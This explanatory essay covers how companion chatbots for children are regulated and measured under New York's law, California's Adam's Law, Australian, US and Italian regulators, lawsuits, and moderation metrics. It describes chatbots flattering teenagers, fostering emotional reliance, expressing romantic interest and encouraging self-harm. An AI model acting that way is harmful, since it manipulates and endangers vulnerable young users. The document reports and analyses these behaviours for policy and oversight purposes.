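New York can seek up to $25,000 per violation and will run a public website for complaints, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). A court could also order a company to shut down the chatbot or destroy data, Levy reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

It's less clear what an operator would have to prove. The law bans features, but even a well-designed chatbot will occasionally flatter a teenager. Flattery may be an accident if it appears in one reply in 10,000, but at one in ten it is plainly how the product works. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that the law leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Until the state or a court settles that, an operator's best evidence is a measured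 rate for each of the twelve categories and a record of what it did to reduce those rates.

#### Adam's Law in California

California's SB 1119 takes its short name, Adam's Law, from Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill. Most of the law's duties start on 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), comes much closer than SB 243 to addressing whether safeguards work.

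Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot that children can use, the operator must assess its risks to them, summarise the test results for each kind of harm and describe the methods used. If the operator relied only on public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. This requirement is sensible for companion apps because general benchmarks are poorly suited to them.

The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour towards children. These include familiar ones, such as encouraging self-harm, and relational ones, such as expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks, claiming a special understanding of the child and encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. An operator could turn these almost directly into labels and test cases. By default, children get no persistent memory or push notifications, and their use is limited to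 one hour per session and two hours a day.

When the danger of self-harm is credible and imminent, the statute requires operators either to notify a linked parent, unless that would risk serious harm to the child, or to offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher writes that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, which leaves out the crisis line option.

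SB 243's rules for minors apply only to users the operator knows are minors, so an operator that never checks ages has fewer duties. Adam's Law removes that advantage by requiring operators either to use an age signal from the user's device or app store or to give everyone the children's protections. An operator that excludes children is exempt from the risk assessment and audits, but must still check ages and publish an outline of how it does so.

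Adam's Law seems to leave a gap in protections for known minors. It deletes SB 243's rules for them, including the reminders every three hours, but gives no separate date for the deletion. Under California's usual rule, the deletion would take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the replacement rules. Operators should keep the old protections running until the replacements take effect.

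Independent audits begin by 2029 and recur every two years, but companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI's advertising brought in about $2.5 million a month in 2026, or $30 million a year, so even the best-known companion company would probably be exempt if it admitted children. The audits will mostly apply to large companies that offer general assistants. Three such assistants did much better than the companion apps in MIRROR-Eval's simulated crises.

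### How regulators obtain evidence

eSafety sent compulsory notices to four companion chatbot companies. The notices seem to have changed some practices as well as revealing them, because Character.AI, Chai and Nomi told the regulator about improvements they had made or planned.

The method depends on honest answers, but eSafety did not verify them. If a company breaches the codes or standards, eSafety can ask the Federal Court for penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach.

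None of the four companies gave eSafety a standard error rate across its tools. Chai said it had no confidence scores because its systems were often "binary or heuristic-based". Even without such scores, a company can measure how often a yes-or-no filter is wrong by having people label a sample of its decisions. In the next round, a regulator could ask for each filter's results on a random sample, along with the labelling instructions.

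The US Federal Trade Commission began a similar inquiry in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children, how they develop and approve characters, and how they make money from engagement. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without first accusing anyone of breaking the law. The question about money is useful because where a company sets a filter's threshold may depend on how much it earns when people keep chatting.

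#### Italy's fine

In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, Replika's owner, €5 million, two years after the order that led the company to remove erotic role-play. The authority found that, when it intervened in February 2023, Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for processing users' data and had an inadequate privacy policy. Luka also had no way of checking ages, although it said it excluded minors. The authority said the age checks Luka added later were still deficient.

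The fine was for breaches of privacy law and does not establish that Replika's replies harmed anyone or that its filters failed. But the finding about age applies to moderation generally, because a company that announces a rule must be able to show how it enforces it. The authority also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

### What a court examines

In a negligence case, much depends on whether the company could have foreseen the harm. User reports, staff warnings and published research can help show that it could. With hundreds of confirmed reports about self-harm material, Character.AI could hardly argue that it did not know about the problem, but its lawyers could still argue that nothing suggested a particular user was in danger.

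Because liability can depend on what a company could have foreseen, a company may avoid testing its chatbot so that it has no record of dangerous replies and can say it didn't know about them. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because negligence also covers what a reasonable company would have found out, and outside researchers have now published many of these failures. Required risk assessments further reduce the incentive to avoid testing. A known problem left alone for months is probably the worst evidence against a company, so companies should still record what they did about each bad result.

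#### What the company logged

The lawsuit by Adam Raine's family shows how the output of a company's own filter can become evidence. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with confidence above 90%, and that the company did not stop the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility and has said that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

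Both sets of numbers could be correct. A large count of referrals would show that the system repeatedly detected danger, but not whether the rest of each reply was safe or why no stronger action followed the tenth or fiftieth referral. The figure California will collect has the same weakness.

To answer such questions, an operator needs a record of each serious flag: the time, the score, the threshold, the model and policy versions, what the user saw, and any reviewer decision. Without the version numbers, engineers may not be able to work out a year later why the chatbot answered as it did.

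Adam's Law will require some of these records. If an operator has alerted a parent to an imminent threat, or knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must keep the relevant chats for at least three years. Documents that auditors need must be kept while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterwards, but neither rule justifies keeping every intimate chat.

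#### Whether the safety claims were true

State attorneys general have relied heavily on consumer protection law, under which a false statement about safety can be a violation in itself. Kentucky's attorney general filed the first state suit against a companion chatbot company, Character.AI, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI exposed children to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm, and misled the public about how safe it was.

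Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026. Levy reports that they allege the company harmed children and deceived adults. Tech Policy Press, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), adds that the states accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". No court has decided which account is right, and "industry-leading" is hard to prove or disprove without agreed measurements.

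More specific claims are easier to check. CHAI's undated safety page says the company scans every user message for self-harm, but CHAI told eSafety in 2025 that 22% of its models had no checks on users' messages. These statements seem to conflict, though the page may describe a later system, or users may never have written to those models directly. A court would want to know when the page went up and what the filter covered then. Someone at the company should therefore check each public safety claim against the live system whenever either changes.

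### Five figures an operator should have

An operator can estimate its filter's performance each month from a modest sample. Suppose a chatbot's model writes two million replies in a month and the filter blocks 20,000. Reviewers read a random 1,000 of the blocked replies and find 600 harmful, which suggests that the filter blocked about 12,000 harmful replies. They also read a random 10,000 of the replies that users saw and find 15 harmful, so it probably missed about 2,970. The operator also has records of its review times and appeals.

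| Figure | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of harmful replies | Harmful replies shown ÷ all replies shown | 2,970 ÷ 1,980,000 = 0.15% |
| Recall on a sampled audit | Harmful replies blocked ÷ (harmful replies blocked + harmful replies missed) | 12,000 ÷ 14,970 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | Harmless replies blocked ÷ all harmless replies | 8,000 ÷ 1,985,030 = 0.4% |
| Time to review | Time of decision − time of flag, for each case | Median of 5 minutes |
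| Successful appeals | Decisions reversed ÷ appeals decided | 30 ÷ 120 = 25% |

Prevalence comes closest to measuring what users experience, but it depends on what the policy counts as harmful. If the operator stops counting guilt-tripping, prevalence falls even though the chats haven't changed. Each figure therefore needs a date and a policy version. The operator should also calculate prevalence before filtering, which is about 0.75% here. If prevalence after filtering rises, comparing it with the rate before filtering shows whether the model or the filter got worse.

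The recall of 80% is based on only 15 missed replies, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 71% to 88%. A reported improvement from 80% to 83% on samples of this size would be indistinguishable from noise. Operators should publish the range, and give separate results for minors and for each category of harm where they have enough cases.

A median review time can hide the cases that matter most. If 95 reviews took five minutes and five took 12 hours, the median would be five minutes and the average 41 minutes, so a reader couldn't detect the 12-hour waits from either number. Suicide and violence cases need separate figures, including the slowest times and any cases still open.

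Reports should also compare the number of bans reversed on appeal with the total number of bans. If an operator banned 2,000 people in a month and reversed 30 of the 120 bans that were appealed, it reversed 25% of appealed bans but 1.5% of all bans. A second reviewer could get a better estimate of the error rate by rechecking a random sample of the 1,880 bans that nobody appealed.

### A duty of care or detailed rules

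A duty of care would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harms, without the law listing every precaution. In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urges Congress to impose one on chatbot companies to protect minors, and to require safety tests and published results. The group notes that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. It argues that voluntary promises are a poor substitute because companies can drop them when they get in the way of growth. It cites a finding that large AI companies kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

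A general legal duty suits companion chatbots because they vary so much. A romance app and a homework helper need different safeguards, and a general duty can cover harmful behaviour that legislators didn't anticipate. It also makes it harder for operators to satisfy the law with a notice that doesn't protect users. For example, an operator that knew its character kept encouraging users' suicidal thoughts could not defend itself by pointing to a hotline banner.

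The group also argues that a duty of care and required risk assessments would probably have let OpenAI catch the missing hotline referrals in its teen version of ChatGPT before launch. This is less certain, because OpenAI disputes the finding that referrals were missing and might have passed the product in its own assessment. Independent testing would be a better safeguard than an assessment by the company alone.

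Critics of detailed mandates worry that they will cut children off from useful tools. The Business Council of New York State said an earlier version of the New York bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. California's governor had raised a similar concern in 2025, when he vetoed a stricter bill on minors' chatbots. He objected to "such broad restrictions on the use of conversational AI tools" in his veto message, reproduced in a California Legislature analysis.

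Ambrose adds that nearly 100 state chatbot bills could leave companies with a patchwork of rules that is expensive to follow and still fails to protect children. He opposes legal limits on time and content, and prefers parental controls and targeted rules, including one for children's conversations about suicide. Fixed rules can miss their purpose. A reminder every three hours doesn't help someone who reaches a crisis in ten minutes, and a law that sets the interval could keep companies using it even if research found something better.

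But Ambrose also objects to "nebulous definitions of 'harm'", and a duty of care is also vague. The meaning of "reasonable" becomes clear only as courts decide cases, and companies often settle before a ruling. A large company can pay lawyers to estimate what a jury would accept, but a company with seven employees may either ignore the duty or block any message that sounds sad.

The better arrangement is a duty of care with a few fixed rules where the right conduct is hardly disputed, such as referring suicidal users to help and reporting child abuse material. The law should also specify what operators must measure, so that small companies know what evidence will count in their favour. Adam's Law partly follows this approach by combining risk assessments with specific prohibitions, but it has no general duty of care. Families can sue under it for a failed crisis protocol or a prohibited behaviour,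 but not for a careless risk assessment alone.

Its audit exemption is also too broad. A full audit of policies and internal controls could be too expensive for a small operator, but a sampled audit might be affordable. Reading the 11,000 replies in the example at 30 seconds each would take one person about 92 hours, or a little over two weeks of work. Checking for relational harms would require longer excerpts and more time, and the operator would need a lawful basis for letting an outsider read the chats. Still, a company the size of Nomi could probably afford to do this once a year.
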